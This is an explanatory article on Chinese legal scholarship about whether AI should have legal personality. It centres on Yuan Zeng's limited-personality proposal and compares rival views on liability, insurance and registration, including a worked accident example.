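# Yuan Zeng and the Chinese debate over AI as a legal subject

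## Yuan Zeng's proposal of limited legal personality

Yuan Zeng (袁曾, born 1988) is a Chinese legal scholar who argued in 2017 that artificial intelligence should have limited legal personality. He returned to the question three years later in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* (roughly, "the legal personality of AI revisited from a functional perspective"). Yuan (2020) lists his fields as civil, commercial and maritime law, and his posts as a part-time research position at Sun Yat-sen University and a postdoctoral one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He has since written on generative AI.

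Yuan's proposal belongs to a debate over how the law should treat machines that act without step-by-step instruction. The debate covers questions such as who must pay when a driverless car injures a pedestrian, and who, if anyone, owns the copyright when a program writes a book of poems. One camp holds that AI is a tool and that people or companies always answer for what it does. Another would make AI a new type of legal person, an "electronic person" alongside human beings and companies. The limited personality Yuan proposes lies between these two positions, though scholars disagree about where.

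### Subjects, objects and persons in law

A legal subject is an entity that can hold rights and owe duties. A legal object, which people own, use or protect, can do neither. Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, uses a cat to explain the difference. If a stranger injures the cat, its owner can claim compensation, and the owner is free to give the cat to a friend. Both are legal relations between human beings, and the cat is only their object. Even a statute that protects animals does not give the cat rights.

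Legal personality is the status of being a legal subject. Not all humans have had it. Feng points to slave-owning societies, where an enslaved person had no legal personality and could do nothing that had legal effect. Non-human entities can also have it. A company, for example, can buy land and rent a building in its own name. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord sues the company and is paid from the company's assets. The shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, although courts sometimes hold them liable for the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

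Lawyers call a company's personality a legal fiction, meaning that the law treats the company as a person although it is not one in fact. A company has no mind or body, so human beings decide and sign on its behalf, under rules in its charter, and the law counts their acts as the company's. Under the Chinese criminal code, a court can fine a company but can imprison only the responsible managers and staff. A company is thus a legal subject, but its capacity for responsibility (its ability in law to bear the consequences of its own acts) is narrower than a human being's.

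When the AI debate began, Chinese legislation recognised three kinds of legal subject: natural persons, legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*, note that the legislation had no provision on the status of AI.

### Why the question arose in 2017

In May 2017, a Chinese publisher released a book of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, priced at nearly 50 yuan. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, recounts that Microsoft had also posted the chatbot's poems on Chinese websites under 27 pen names, without readers noticing anything odd about the poets. Microsoft, the publisher and the public all regarded Xiaoice as the author, but it could not legally be one because it had no legal personality.

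On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's central government, issued its development plan for a new generation of AI. Guo Shaofei (2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论*, supports making AI a legal subject by quoting the plan's instruction to "clarify the legal subject of AI and related rights, duties and responsibilities". The Chinese wording could equally mean settling which human being or company is responsible where AI is involved, so both camps could claim to be doing what the government had asked.

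The European Parliament had taken up the same question a few months earlier. Its legal affairs committee published a draft report on civil law rules for robots on 31 May 2016 and adopted it on 12 January 2017, and the full Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February. In paragraph 59, according to Guo, the Parliament recommended that any assessment of future legislation consider the possible legal solutions, including a specific legal status for robots in the long run. Under that status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would be electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. The Parliament asked for a study of the idea but did not create the status.

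The Chinese discussion predates the State Council's plan. Four months earlier, in March, a commentary in the *Beijing Youth Daily* (2017) called for a clear standard on whether AI can be a legal subject. But the plan probably encouraged the discussion. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, observes that publications on AI in criminal law grew explosively from 2017 and suspects that the policy signal contributed. The article criticizes much of the new literature as an academic bubble, produced by joining "AI" to one branch of law after another.

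Civil lawyers also had a practical reason to take an interest. China was drafting its civil code, so a scholar's view on who should pay when a robot injures someone had some prospect of becoming law. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, urged the drafters to respond to AI in the rules on personality rights, data, intellectual property and liability for harm.

### The argument of the 2017 article

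Yuan's article, *人工智能有限法律人格审视* ("an examination of the limited legal personality of AI"), appeared in the fifth 2017 issue of the journal *Oriental Law*. A year later, Sun summarised it in the same journal as a three-step argument.

Yuan argues that AI has an independent and autonomous capacity to act, which qualifies it to enjoy legal rights and to bear duties and responsibility. He concludes that it should have legal personality.

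Civil lawyers distinguish the capacity to hold rights from the capacity to act, which is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own conduct. A newborn child can own a house but cannot sell it, so the capacity to hold rights does not depend on the capacity to act. Yuan, however, needs to infer that AI can hold rights from the fact that it acts independently. One may accept that a driverless car picks its own route, in ways its makers did not lay down, and still regard the car as property, just as a dog is property even though it does things nobody told it to do. Sun's short summary contains no premise that would justify Yuan's inference, and much of the later dispute is about whether anything can justify it.

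In the second step, Yuan argues that AI can bear the consequences of its conduct only to a limited extent. For example, a robot that breaks a shop window has no money of its own to pay for the glass. AI therefore needs special legal rules and a special scheme of liability, and these restrictions make its legal personality a limited one.

Yang and Zhang objected to the word "limited" almost at once, in a 2017 conference paper that Sun also summarises. They argued that the word describes a reduced version of human legal capacity without explaining what kind of personality AI has. Because humans make AI, Yang and Zhang wanted it to have a separate status, created by legal fiction and ranked below that of humans. They agreed with Yuan that AI should be a legal subject with a lesser status than humans, but disagreed about how to construct that status.

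The comparison between AI and companies was already part of the argument in 2017. According to Sun, who draws on Yuan's article, Gabriel Hallevy, who has written on the criminal liability of AI, held that AI has no soul and that its personality is bound to be limited, but that its position in criminal law is no different from a company's. The comparison is useful to Yuan because the company is the standard example of a legal subject that is not human and cannot bear every kind of responsibility.

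In the third step, which concerns institutions, Yuan asks for clear rules on who is responsible for harm, compulsory liability insurance, a system of supervision centred on human interests, and faster work on an "AI Development Law". These measures are meant to let AI develop within a range that people can control.

### Who pays, and which rights the AI gets

Of these measures, insurance best answers the victim's question. In the scheme Feng describes for robots, the manufacturer or owner has to buy a policy, as a car owner does, and the cost of accidents is spread across everyone who pays premiums. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, the insurer pays the pedestrian, and the robot, which has no assets, contributes nothing. If the legislature writes the scheme that way, nobody has to prove first that a particular engineer made a mistake.

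Insurance works just as well without legal personality, which is a difficulty for the 2017 proposal. A car, for example, is insured as property and is not a legal person. Sun reports that Si Xiao and Cao Jianfeng, who also took part in the 2017 debate, treated compulsory insurance, compensation funds, strict liability and legal personality as separate options from which a legislature could choose by balancing the interests involved. Yuan combined insurance with legal personality, but Sun's summary does not explain what personality adds once the insurance is in place, or who pays when the damage exceeds the cover. Yuan addressed the second problem in 2020 by proposing "piercing the AI veil", a rule modelled on the exception in company law, to hold the people behind the machine liable.

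Sun's summary gives even less detail on rights. It reports Yuan's view that AI is qualified to enjoy "legal rights" but does not list any. A later writer, Fu Shuju, is more specific. In *生成式人工智能视域下的人权* (2023), Fu defends limited personality for systems such as ChatGPT but excludes rights and duties that depend on having a human body or a family. The AI would have no right to life or health, and no rights or duties arising from kinship, such as those of inheritance. Fu also mentions guardianship of minors as a possible model, in which an adult acts for a child whose own capacity is incomplete. Fu does not cite Yuan in this passage, so the list is one later supporter's version of limited personality and cannot be attributed to Yuan.

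The rights and duties that remain after these exclusions mostly concern property and contract. An AI could own assets, perhaps hold a copyright, make agreements, and owe compensation, more or less as a company does.

### Affirmation or compromise

Scholars who survey the debate classify Yuan differently. Sun lists limited legal personality as one of ten separate positions. Guo divides theories into those that treat AI as an object and those that treat it as a subject, and places Yuan in the second group. Feng distinguishes views that affirm AI personality, deny it or take a middle position, and cites only Yuan's article for the first group. Feng places Yi Jiming in the middle group. Yi argues that AI is neither a thing nor a person, because its ability to think takes it beyond the concept of a thing but it still functions as a tool.

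In the abstract of his 2020 article, Yuan himself distinguishes three positions on legal personality for AI: denial, affirmation and limitation. He argues that neither full denial nor full affirmation meets practical needs, and presents limited personality as the compromise. Fu divides views on generative AI similarly, into the tool view, the independent-subject view and limited personality, and prefers the last.

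Feng rejects a compromise category because an entity either is a legal subject or is not. How many rights it has is a separate question that arises only if it is one. A company cannot be imprisoned and has fewer rights than a human being, yet it is fully a legal subject. By the same reasoning, an AI with three rights and one duty would also be a legal subject, so anyone who wants to give it even those few rights has affirmed its legal personality.

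Feng seems to be right on the logic. Under Yuan's proposal an AI could be a party to a legal relation, while on the object view it never could, any more than the cat could, and there is no halfway point between those positions. But "compromise" is a fair description of who pays for accidents. With compulsory insurance and human supervision, people and companies carry the cost under Yuan's scheme much as they do under the object view.

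The terminology has not settled since. The more recent article *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* rejects denial, agency and limitation theories as incoherent and argues for independent subject status for AI. Yet it proposes treating AI as a person with restricted capacity for civil acts, under a guardian. This is also a limit, though on what the AI may do by itself rather than on which rights it may hold. The two proposals are therefore closer than their labels suggest.

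Yuan has to prove more if limited personality is classed as a form of affirmation rather than a compromise. He can defend a compromise by showing little more than that it works better than the extremes, but to defend affirmation he has to show that AI meets the conditions for being a legal subject at all. For Feng, these include a will that can grasp rights and duties as such. In 2017 Yuan relied on the claim that AI acts autonomously, which falls well short of that condition. In his 2020 article he disputes the test itself, arguing that the law confers personality as a functional arrangement to meet practical needs.

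## The case for treating AI as an object, and Yuan's functional reply

In 2017, the year of Yuan's first article, the legal scholar Wu Handong wrote in *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* that robots controlled by civil subjects, meaning natural persons or groups of them, do not yet qualify for independent legal status. Later writers often quote this one-sentence denial, but its scope is open to dispute. Feng cites Wu as the representative of the object view, on the grounds that a robot is not a living human being and, unlike a company, is not a group of human beings with a will of its own. Sun emphasizes the word "controlled" and infers that a robot outside anyone's control might qualify.

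Two other writers in Sun's survey reject legal personality for AI more firmly. Hao Tiechuan calls AI a tool of labour that people can make and destroy. He compares it to the Monkey King of Chinese legend, with human beings as the Buddha and the monk who keep him in check. Zheng Ge argues that legal personality for robots is superfluous because human beings ultimately bear the liability, whatever form a robot's responsibility takes. Zheng's objection, also from 2017, is probably the hardest for Yuan to answer. Feng's 2019 article offers a theory to support these denials.

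### Rules without an "ought"

Feng starts from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who saw law as an order that regulates human behaviour and "person" as shorthand. Lawyers collect the rights and duties that concern one human being under a single name instead of listing each one. On this view, even a natural person is, in law, a bundle of rights and duties.

So far, nothing prevents a legislature from collecting some rights and duties under the name of a machine. Feng blocks this by setting two conditions for being a legal subject:

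- The entity must have the legal qualification to hold rights and owe duties, which a legislature grants for reasons of policy.
- It must actually have the will to use rights and follow duties.

A right is useful only to someone who can ask what others must do for them and choose whether to insist on it. A duty works only on someone who knows of it and can adjust their conduct with the sanction in mind. On this account, will is necessary for being a legal subject but not sufficient. Enslaved people had will, but the law of slave-owning societies still refused to recognize them as legal subjects.

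Feng applies the conditions to chimpanzees before turning to robots. Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, cooperate and grieve for dead relatives. If a keeper hits a chimpanzee for snatching another's banana, it will stop snatching. According to Feng, it has learned that snatching leads to being hit, but not that snatching is wrong. A person who refrains from killing because one ought not to kill is following a norm, which requires more than regular behaviour.

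Feng thinks robots are in the chimpanzee's position. Feng uses "robot" to mean a system that derives its own rules from examples. Programs that only follow rules written in advance are plainly tools, and Feng sets superintelligent systems aside because their arrival would overturn the legal order. A learning system in a court can link the facts of past cases to their outcomes and show the judge which earlier case matches the present one. But it does not understand why like cases should be treated alike, and it adjusts its behaviour only to permissions and punishments it encounters as facts.

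The court example is dated, because a current chatbot can explain at length why like cases deserve like treatment. Feng could answer that producing the explanation is different from recognising a duty, but then it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to pass the test.

A bigger difficulty is that, although Feng says only human beings meet both conditions, many human beings strictly speaking fail the second. Newborn babies and some adults with severe dementia cannot grasp an "ought", yet all of them are legal subjects. One could reply that the law considers the species rather than the individual, but then being a legal subject depends on membership of the species and not on will. Feng also notes that the law counts a legal representative's acts as the acts of a person who lacks capacity, so it seems that a legal subject can rely on someone else's will.

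### Why a company is not a precedent

Supporters of AI personality compare AI to a company because a company's will also comes from human beings. Feng replies that each of a company's rights, duties and liabilities can be traced back to human beings. If a customer owes the company money, an officer named under its charter collects it. If the company breaks a duty, some officer has broken it, and the members pay out of their collective property. Hallevy argues that robots can commit crimes because companies can. Feng thinks this argument fails because a human being committed the company's crime. Liu makes the same point about corporate crime, arguing that the managers meet and decide, and that a company cannot form a will without them.

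Feng sees two differences between a robot and a company. First, humans are members of a company but only the makers of a robot. Second, officers act for a company, but nobody acts for a robot, which moves on its own. If the law connects a robot's conduct with a human at all, it has to count the robot's act as the human's, whereas it counts an officer's act as the company's.

The first difference is real. The second describes present practice and could change, since a statute could appoint someone to sue and sign contracts in an AI's name. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* proposes a guardian, who could do much of this. An AI with such a representative would rely on a human's will, roughly as a company does. But this solution is a problem for Yuan because it makes no use of the AI's own autonomy, on which he relied in 2017, and a legislature could just as easily appoint a representative for a warehouse.

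Feng also explains why the law gives companies separate personality in the first place. Apart from convenience, the main reason is to mark off liability. Besides protecting the shareholders' own money, separate personality has two effects:

- The company's creditors have first call on its assets, ahead of the private creditors of its shareholders.
- Neither the shareholders nor their private creditors can pull the investment out when the company runs into trouble.

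All of this serves the people who invest in companies or trade with them, so Feng accepts a functional explanation of company personality. But Feng denies that separate liability for robots would be similarly useful, and a comparison with pets shows how it could do harm. If a dog's owner set aside a sum as the dog's "own property" and told a passer-by the dog had bitten that compensation was limited to that sum, the owner would merely avoid paying part of what was owed.

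### Paying the victim without a new legal person

Feng describes three ways to compensate victims of harm caused by robots, none of which requires the robot to be a legal subject. In the simplest, the owner pays, or the maker if the design was faulty, or the user if misuse caused the accident. In the second, owners, makers and users set up a compensation fund, and victims claim against it up to a limit. Some losses above the limit may go unpaid, which Feng thinks society could tolerate for the sake of the robot industry. The fund, not the robot, would be a legal person. The third is compulsory insurance, which a fund could top up where the cover runs out.

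Liu agrees that insurance and funds are still forms of human liability. Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, uses insurance to support the opposite view. A company can pay its debts from its registered capital, and Shi suggests that compulsory insurance money could do the same for an AI. Insurance is therefore compatible with either view. Feng's argument is still strong enough for its purpose, because those who want to add a new kind of legal person have to show a need for it.

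Feng allows one exception. The people behind a robot must answer for it unless the robot can itself profit from its operation. Feng does not develop the point, but an AI that kept its own earnings would at least have something to pay with.

### Liu's charge of false problems

Liu doubts that much of this literature has a real subject. Liu's article criticizes the field as a whole and does not name Yuan or his 2017 article in its text or notes. Liu complains that scholars classify thefts from cash machines under "AI", although cash machines have no autonomy and China's first went into service in 1987. Liu also considers the robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015 to be ordinary automated machinery, and the death an industrial accident.

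Liu is most critical of the case of Sophia, the humanoid robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship in October 2017. Liu regards the citizenship as a publicity stunt and the question of AI personality that scholars drew from it as entirely a pseudo-problem. This criticism is fair against anyone who argues from Sophia, but weaker against an argument that starts from traffic accidents and copyright, though Liu thinks existing law can handle those too.

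Liu's practical questions are harder for Yuan to avoid. If an AI holds a copyright and its developer takes the work, can the AI sue the developer? Does an engineer need the AI's consent before deleting part of its program? Does the AI's owner still own it? Which of the many kinds of robot would qualify? A proposal for limited personality has to answer these questions because the answers would define the limits.

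### Yuan's functional argument of 2020

The journal received Yuan's second article in October 2018 and published it in January 2020. He submitted it before the articles by Feng and Liu appeared, so although he answers the object view, he was not replying to either of them.

The abstract begins with problems that the widespread use of AI has already caused: who is liable for harm, what rights an AI can hold, and who owns intellectual property. Yuan holds that the law can settle them only by deciding whether AI has legal personality and of what kind. He argues from history that the circle of legal persons has widened over time and that lawmakers created fictional persons such as companies. He concludes that recognising legal personality is a functional arrangement, made to meet practical needs.

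On this basis, Yuan defends limited personality as the practical middle course, with "piercing the AI veil" as the first rule for attributing responsibility. The journal's English abstract obscures the rule's origin in company law by rendering it as a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability".

With the functional argument, Yuan replies directly to Feng's condition of will. If lawmakers grant personality to solve problems, a robot does not need to grasp an "ought" to receive it, any more than a trust does. Yuan's abstract does not mention autonomous action, which was the basis of the 2017 argument. The more recent *Beyond Personhood* supports the functional reading of history. It traces legal personhood from Roman law through corporations and trusts to environmental entities, and argues that personhood has served the practical aims of government rather than reflecting moral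 agency.

The history is less uniform than Yuan's abstract suggests. Freeing enslaved people also extended legal personhood, but it would be odd to call that a functional arrangement. In *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (2022) say that modern law recognises natural persons because human beings have equal worth, and recognises companies and other organisations because this makes trade easier and safer. They put AI with the organisations. Yuan could accept this distinction without giving up much of his argument, and it would help him explain why an AI's rights may be narrower than a human being's. It might not satisfy Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), who in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* reject subject status for generative AI on grounds of human dignity.

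Even so, the history shows only that a legislature may create a new legal person when it has a good reason, not that AI provides one. Shi also treats legal personality as a question of what serves human interests and finds no theoretical obstacle to granting it to AI, but still concludes that doing so is not urgent while existing law can cope. Someone can therefore accept everything Yuan says about function and still agree with Feng on what to do now.

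### What "limited" can mean

Feng objects to robot "quasi-personality" and similar half-way categories on the ground that an entity either is a legal subject or is not. But Feng accepts that a subject may have few rights, so Yuan could answer that an AI is fully a legal subject with a short list of rights. The wording of Yuan's 2020 abstract, which refers to acknowledging the limited nature of AI's legal personality, allows this answer, but the abstract does not list the rights.

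Much like Fu, Wang and Wang would admit AI to property law but not to family law. Their "technical person" would exist from registration until deregistration. Registration would be a formal answer to Liu's question about which robots qualify, but lawmakers would still have to decide which ones may register.

Legal personality can also be limited to certain situations. *论机器人的法律人格* (2018), which appeared in the same journal as Yuan's second article, proposes keeping AI an object in principle but treating it as a subject, by legal fiction, in specified circumstances. Chinese civil law already does something similar for an unborn child, which counts as able to hold rights where an inheritance or a gift is at stake. This resembles the half-way status that Feng rules out, but whether something is a subject still has a yes-or-no answer in each matter, even if the answer differs between matters.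 Feng's objection therefore does not rule out limited personality, but it does require Yuan to be precise about what the AI may do.

### What personality adds when people pay anyway

Zheng's objection is harder to answer. Piercing the veil is an exception in company law, but Yuan's abstract makes it the first rule for AI. If responsibility normally passes through the AI to the people behind it, the AI does not shield them. That avoids the trick with the dog, but it also gives up the main benefit that Feng finds in company personality.

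Suppose a delivery robot causes 500,000 yuan of damage and carries insurance for 300,000. On the object view, the owner is liable, the insurer pays 300,000 and the owner pays the other 200,000. Under Yuan's rule, the robot is liable, but if "the people behind it" means the owner, the payments are the same, because the insurer pays 300,000 and the victim recovers the other 200,000 from the owner.

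Yuan's two proposals are compatible, because a legal system can treat something as a legal subject and still hold humans liable for it. A Chinese partnership, for example, is a legal subject although its partners may have to pay its debts. Wang and Wang base their proposal on this kind of organisation. A creditor would first claim against the technical person's own assets, and the owner or manager would be liable for any shortfall.

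The value of the combination depends on what else the legal person does. A partnership lets several people own things and make contracts under one name, which an AI with a single owner doesn't need. If a maker, a software supplier and an operator are all involved with one machine, a single registered defendant might well help a victim, but a statute could achieve the same by making the registered owner pay first and recover from the others later.

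Wang and Wang also suggest that the law could cap the owner's liability. If the cap in the example were 100,000 yuan and the robot had no assets of its own, the victim would lose 100,000 yuan. Treating the robot as a separate person would then change the outcome, but at the victim's expense. Feng's compensation fund can have the same effect without giving AI legal personality.

A shop can let software accept orders without the law treating the software as a person, so contracts are not a reason to give AI legal personality either. Sun reports that two American model laws of 1999 recognise "electronic agents", programs that can start or answer transactions without a human being reviewing each step. The laws' definitions of a "person" do not include these programs.

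Intellectual property looks more promising for Yuan. If a program writes a poem and the law recognises no human author, legal personality would allow the AI to hold the copyright. Liu would reply that machine output is not a "work" in the legal sense, so there is no copyright to hold. Even if a legislature created one, Yuan's veil rule deals with responsibility, and he does not explain in his abstract whether the income would also pass through to the people behind the AI. In Wang and Wang's scheme, all the benefits finally go to the owner or manager, who could have held the copyright from the start. If the AI kept the income instead, it would be close to Feng's exception for a robot that profits from its own operation. Yuan would then have to explain why responsibility should still pass first to the people behind the AI when it has money to compensate its victims.

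## Proposals that give AI a fuller legal status

Guo's 2018 proposal goes further than Yuan's on liability. It makes an AI that causes harm liable itself, while the people or companies behind it are liable only indirectly and for a reduced amount. Guo expects this reduction to encourage investment in AI. Yuan's veil rule passes responsibility through the machine to the people behind it, whereas Guo leaves at least part of it with the machine. Guo therefore needs a stronger reason to treat the machine as a subject that can be liable.

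### Guo's electronic person

Guo defines an electronic person as a machine or system that uses electronic technology, has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. Guo chose the term after rejecting "machine", which excludes software without a body; "robot", which includes factory arms without any intelligence; and "artificial person", which could describe a company.

The definition depends mainly on autonomy. Guo excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems because they only carry out steps that people have set, but includes driverless cars because they judge the traffic and decide when to brake. Guo intends the status for the AI of 2018 as well as future human-level systems, but leaves superintelligence out of the discussion.

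Guo's definition covers a great deal of software, and software is easy to copy. If one program drives a thousand taxis, there could be one electronic person or a thousand. The number matters when a taxi hits someone, because it determines whose money is available. In *The Responsibility Anchor*, He (2026) argues that the literatures on AI personality and on insurance both assume without argument that there is something for liability to attach to. Guo's definition describes what kind of thing that is but doesn't explain how to count it.

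### The precedents

Guo argues from practice, history and legal theory. The argument from practice rests on four cases, including the European Parliament's resolution, which was only a recommendation.

Paro is a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal that carers use with elderly people. On 7 November 2010 it received an entry in the Japanese household register, with its inventor listed as its father. Guo infers from this that the Japanese government had to some extent recognised intelligent robots as legal subjects, and cites an article by Jennifer Robertson. Robertson also described the case at a conference in Alaska. According to *Research: UAA's Cyber-Ethics Conference brings robots home* (McCoy, 2016), Robertson took the entry to confirm that robots "have an avenue to citizenship".

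A single entry is weak support for that conclusion. Shi describes it as a decision in an individual case, and Guo does not name anything that Paro could own, sign or be sued for as a result. Paro is also a commercial product that hospitals and care homes buy like other equipment.

The American case is a letter that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent to Google on 4 February 2016. Google had asked how federal vehicle safety standards applied to its driverless cars, and according to Guo, the agency replied that the driving system could count as the "driver". But these standards tell manufacturers how to build vehicles. If a standard requires a warning light that the driver can see, for example, engineers designing a car without a human driver need to know what "driver" means before they can comply. The agency could answer that question without making the system able to own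 property or pay for a crash.

Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia is the only one of the four that looks like full recognition, but it is also the weakest evidence. Guo notes that the robot can imitate 62 facial expressions but cannot move about freely. Shi adds that the intelligence it showed in interviews was the work of its developers, who had planned the performances in advance. If Shi is right, Sophia fails Guo's test, because a machine that follows a script is not autonomous.

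Guo admits that recognition is still rare and that some of the cases are only proposals, but sees the world's three largest economies leaning towards legal status for AI. The cases do not support this. Shi lists the same four cases a year later, citing Guo, so Shi's list is not independent confirmation.

### The arguments from history and theory

Guo points out that the law has at times recognized even animals and lifeless things as legal subjects, and concludes that there is room for electronic persons. This historical argument resembles the one Yuan made in 2020 and has the same weakness.

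Guo also argues that AI really has the qualities on which legal status rests, including moral ones. Yuan's functional argument avoids this claim. For Guo, it doesn't matter how a machine produces its mental states or whether it is aware of them. An ordinary adult can judge from a machine's behaviour whether it has these qualities, as we do with one another. On this view, a self-driving car that waits at a red light and steers around a pedestrian displays judgement. Feng would reply that the car shows only regular behaviour, as the chimpanzee does.

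Guo's own example of babies and people in a vegetative state is a bigger problem for the argument. Guo says they are not moral agents, though others owe them moral concern. But they are legal subjects, so moral agency, like will in Feng's argument, cannot be a condition of legal personality. Showing that a car has a little moral agency therefore does little to support giving it legal personality.

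Guo also acknowledges that present AI only partly meets three marks of a subject: freedom, purpose and responsibility. It does fairly well on freedom, poorly on purpose and unclearly on responsibility. Guo says that to close this gap, the law must settle what property an AI has and what its liability rests on. The AI would then become fit to be liable only once the law had made it so. A new company also has nothing until somebody puts money into it, so the proposal is less circular than it sounds. The main question is who would put money into an electronic person, and how much.

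Guo's most practical argument concerns contracts. A care robot detects that household supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements that the person in its care thinks are not worth the price. If the robot is an object, that person bears all the consequences, and will trust the robot less and watch it more closely. If the robot is an electronic person, Guo says, it can act as that human's agent under the ordinary rules of agency.

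The advantage is smaller than it looks, because an agent who makes a poor bargain within its authority still binds the person it acts for. Agency rules help the customer only if the robot exceeds its authority, and then the shop may be left with a claim against a robot that has no money. A spending limit in the software would protect the customer more cheaply.

### Legal fiction and a register

Yang and Zhang explain in their 2018 article why they rejected the word "limited". Roman law had a doctrine of reduced status, under which a person who was enslaved, for example, lost legal personality. They argue that this doctrine describes changes in an individual human's status. An AI has no human status to lose, so one cannot derive its legal personality by reducing a human's or a company's.

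They would write the lower rank of their fictional personality into the civil code. Chinese law declares all civil subjects equal in legal status, and Yang and Zhang would add "except AI". They also propose a register on the model of the companies register:

- The maker applies to register the production of an AI and receives a certificate, whose date of issue counts as the date of production.
- The certificate names the people responsible for each stage of its making and states what the AI may be used for.
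- Each AI has a unique number, like the number on an identity card.

The register solves part of the counting problem in Guo's proposal, and it would help a victim find the people behind the machine. But registration does not make something a person, since cars are registered too.

Yang and Zhang's AI can do little with its legal personality. It has no property, and they do not expect it to acquire any. It cannot hold copyright even in work it produces without human intervention, because in their view the benefits of AI must go to human beings. When it does harm, it is formally liable, but the humans behind it bear the final liability, much as an employer answers for an employee.

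The AI's own contribution is to stop the harmful conduct. Yang and Zhang compare this to the corporal punishments of feudal societies, where many offenders had nothing to pay with. An authority could rewrite the part of the program that caused the harm, delete a function or scrap the machine. These may be sensible safety measures, but a regulator can order the same for a faulty lift. They do not compensate anyone, and it is doubtful that they punish a program that cannot suffer.

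*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* also defends giving AI status as a legal fiction within a human-centred order. It proposes rules on how an AI subject begins and ends, who supervises it, what it owns and how it bears liability.

### Insurance as the AI's capital

Shi proposes that every intelligent robot be insured before it leaves the factory, which would provide the money that Yang and Zhang's AI lacks. Shi had already outlined this scheme, as a supplement to product liability, in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* (2018), an article on copyright.

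In the 2019 version, the robot is a legal subject but also remains an object, because a human still owns it. The owner holds the robot's earnings and may spend them. If the robot injures someone, compensation comes first from insurance and then from those earnings, an order Shi chose to protect investors. After a payout, the owner can insure the robot again. If no insurer will accept it, the robot must stop taking part in civil life, and an owner who lets it continue uninsured is jointly liable for everything it does.

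The last rule implies that the owner of a properly insured robot is not personally liable. This actually uses the robot's separate personality, and gives investors the protection that Feng finds in company law. But it leaves the victim unpaid when the insurance and the robot's earnings run out. An owner could make this worse by spending the earnings early. Shi's outline has no rule against that, whereas company law restricts what shareholders may take out of a company.

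Shi sees no urgent need for the scheme because courts can treat a robot's poem as the work of the human who used the robot, and product liability and compulsory insurance can deal with accidents involving driverless cars. Shi found hardly anyone who wanted to use legal personality to solve the problem of car accidents.

Another critic, Feng Jue (not the Feng Jie discussed earlier), puts the burden of proof on those who want legal personality for AI for practical reasons. In *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, an article on the assets behind liability for self-driving cars, Feng Jue complains that they have mostly just compared AI with companies. Shi goes further by explaining where the capital comes from.

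### The AI as a ward

Sun Na of Xi'an Jiaotong University proposed guardianship for AI in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, published in the journal *法学论坛* ("Law Forum") in 2024. Sun Na would place AI among people with restricted capacity, who in Chinese law include children from the age of eight and adults who cannot fully understand their own conduct. They may do simple things alone, such as buying a snack, but a guardian has to approve larger transactions.

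Sun Na says that the theories of denial, agency and limitation are incoherent and overlook what is essential about current AI. The abstract names these theories without explaining the contradiction in each, and does not mention Yuan. "Limitation" fits his proposal, but Shi lists four other works that also favour limited personality. The English version of the abstract has "legal fiction" instead of "limitation", probably by mistake, since Sun Na's own proposal relies on legal fiction.

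Li Sen (2024), who defends the object view in *生成式人工智能客体属性的挑战与回应*, makes the same complaint, finding ideas such as the "limited subject" inconsistent. Sun Na concludes that AI needs an independent status and Li that it should have none, so the complaint alone is not enough for a legislature to choose between them. The complaint also seems mistaken about Yuan, since an AI with few rights is no more contradictory than a child with a guardian. The "limitation" in the theory Sun Na rejects and the "restricted" in the status Sun Na proposes are the same word in Chinese.

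### One accident under each proposal

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. An AI-driven street sweeper owned by a cleaning company crashes into a shop and causes 1,000,000 yuan of damage. The insurance attached to the sweeper covers 300,000 yuan. The shopkeeper is not at fault, the sweeper has earned nothing, and everyone who is liable can pay.

| Proposal | Insurance pays | People or companies behind the AI pay | Shopkeeper's loss |
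|---|---|---|---|
| Object view | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Yuan | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Guo | 300,000 | 0 to 700,000 | 700,000 to 0 |
| Yang and Zhang | 300,000 | 700,000 | 0 |
| Shi | 300,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
| Sun Na | 300,000 | up to 700,000 | 0 or more |

The result under the object view assumes that the law holds the owner liable without proof of fault. If a design defect caused the crash, the maker would pay instead. The result also depends on the 300,000 yuan being insurance. If the sweeper had earned that money, it would belong to the owner, who would pay the full million.

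Yuan's row in the table involves more guesswork, because his 2020 abstract does not specify whether the people behind the AI are its owner, its maker or both, or whether they owe the whole shortfall. The row is based on the assumption that they owe all of it. But in company law, a creditor who wants to pierce the corporate veil normally has to show that shareholders abused the company's separate status. If Yuan's proposal includes this requirement, a shopkeeper who could not prove abuse would lose 700,000 yuan.

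Under Guo's proposal, how much the shopkeeper recovers depends on how far the owner's indirect liability is reduced, and Guo gives no figure. If the law capped that liability at 200,000 yuan, the shopkeeper would recover 500,000 and lose 500,000. With a cap of zero, the shopkeeper would lose 700,000. "Reduced" could also mean only that the electronic person's money is used first, so that the owner pays 700,000 instead of a million, in which case Guo's result is the same as Yuan's.

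Yang and Zhang's row assumes that humans are ultimately liable for the whole sum and that they took out the insurance, since the AI in this proposal owns nothing. Shi's row assumes that there is no defect for which the maker is liable. For Sun Na, the table applies the existing Chinese rule on wards, under which compensation comes out of the ward's own property and the guardian pays the rest. A court may reduce the guardian's share if the guardian carried out their duties properly. What would count as proper supervision of a street sweeper is an open question.

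### Where Yuan stands among them

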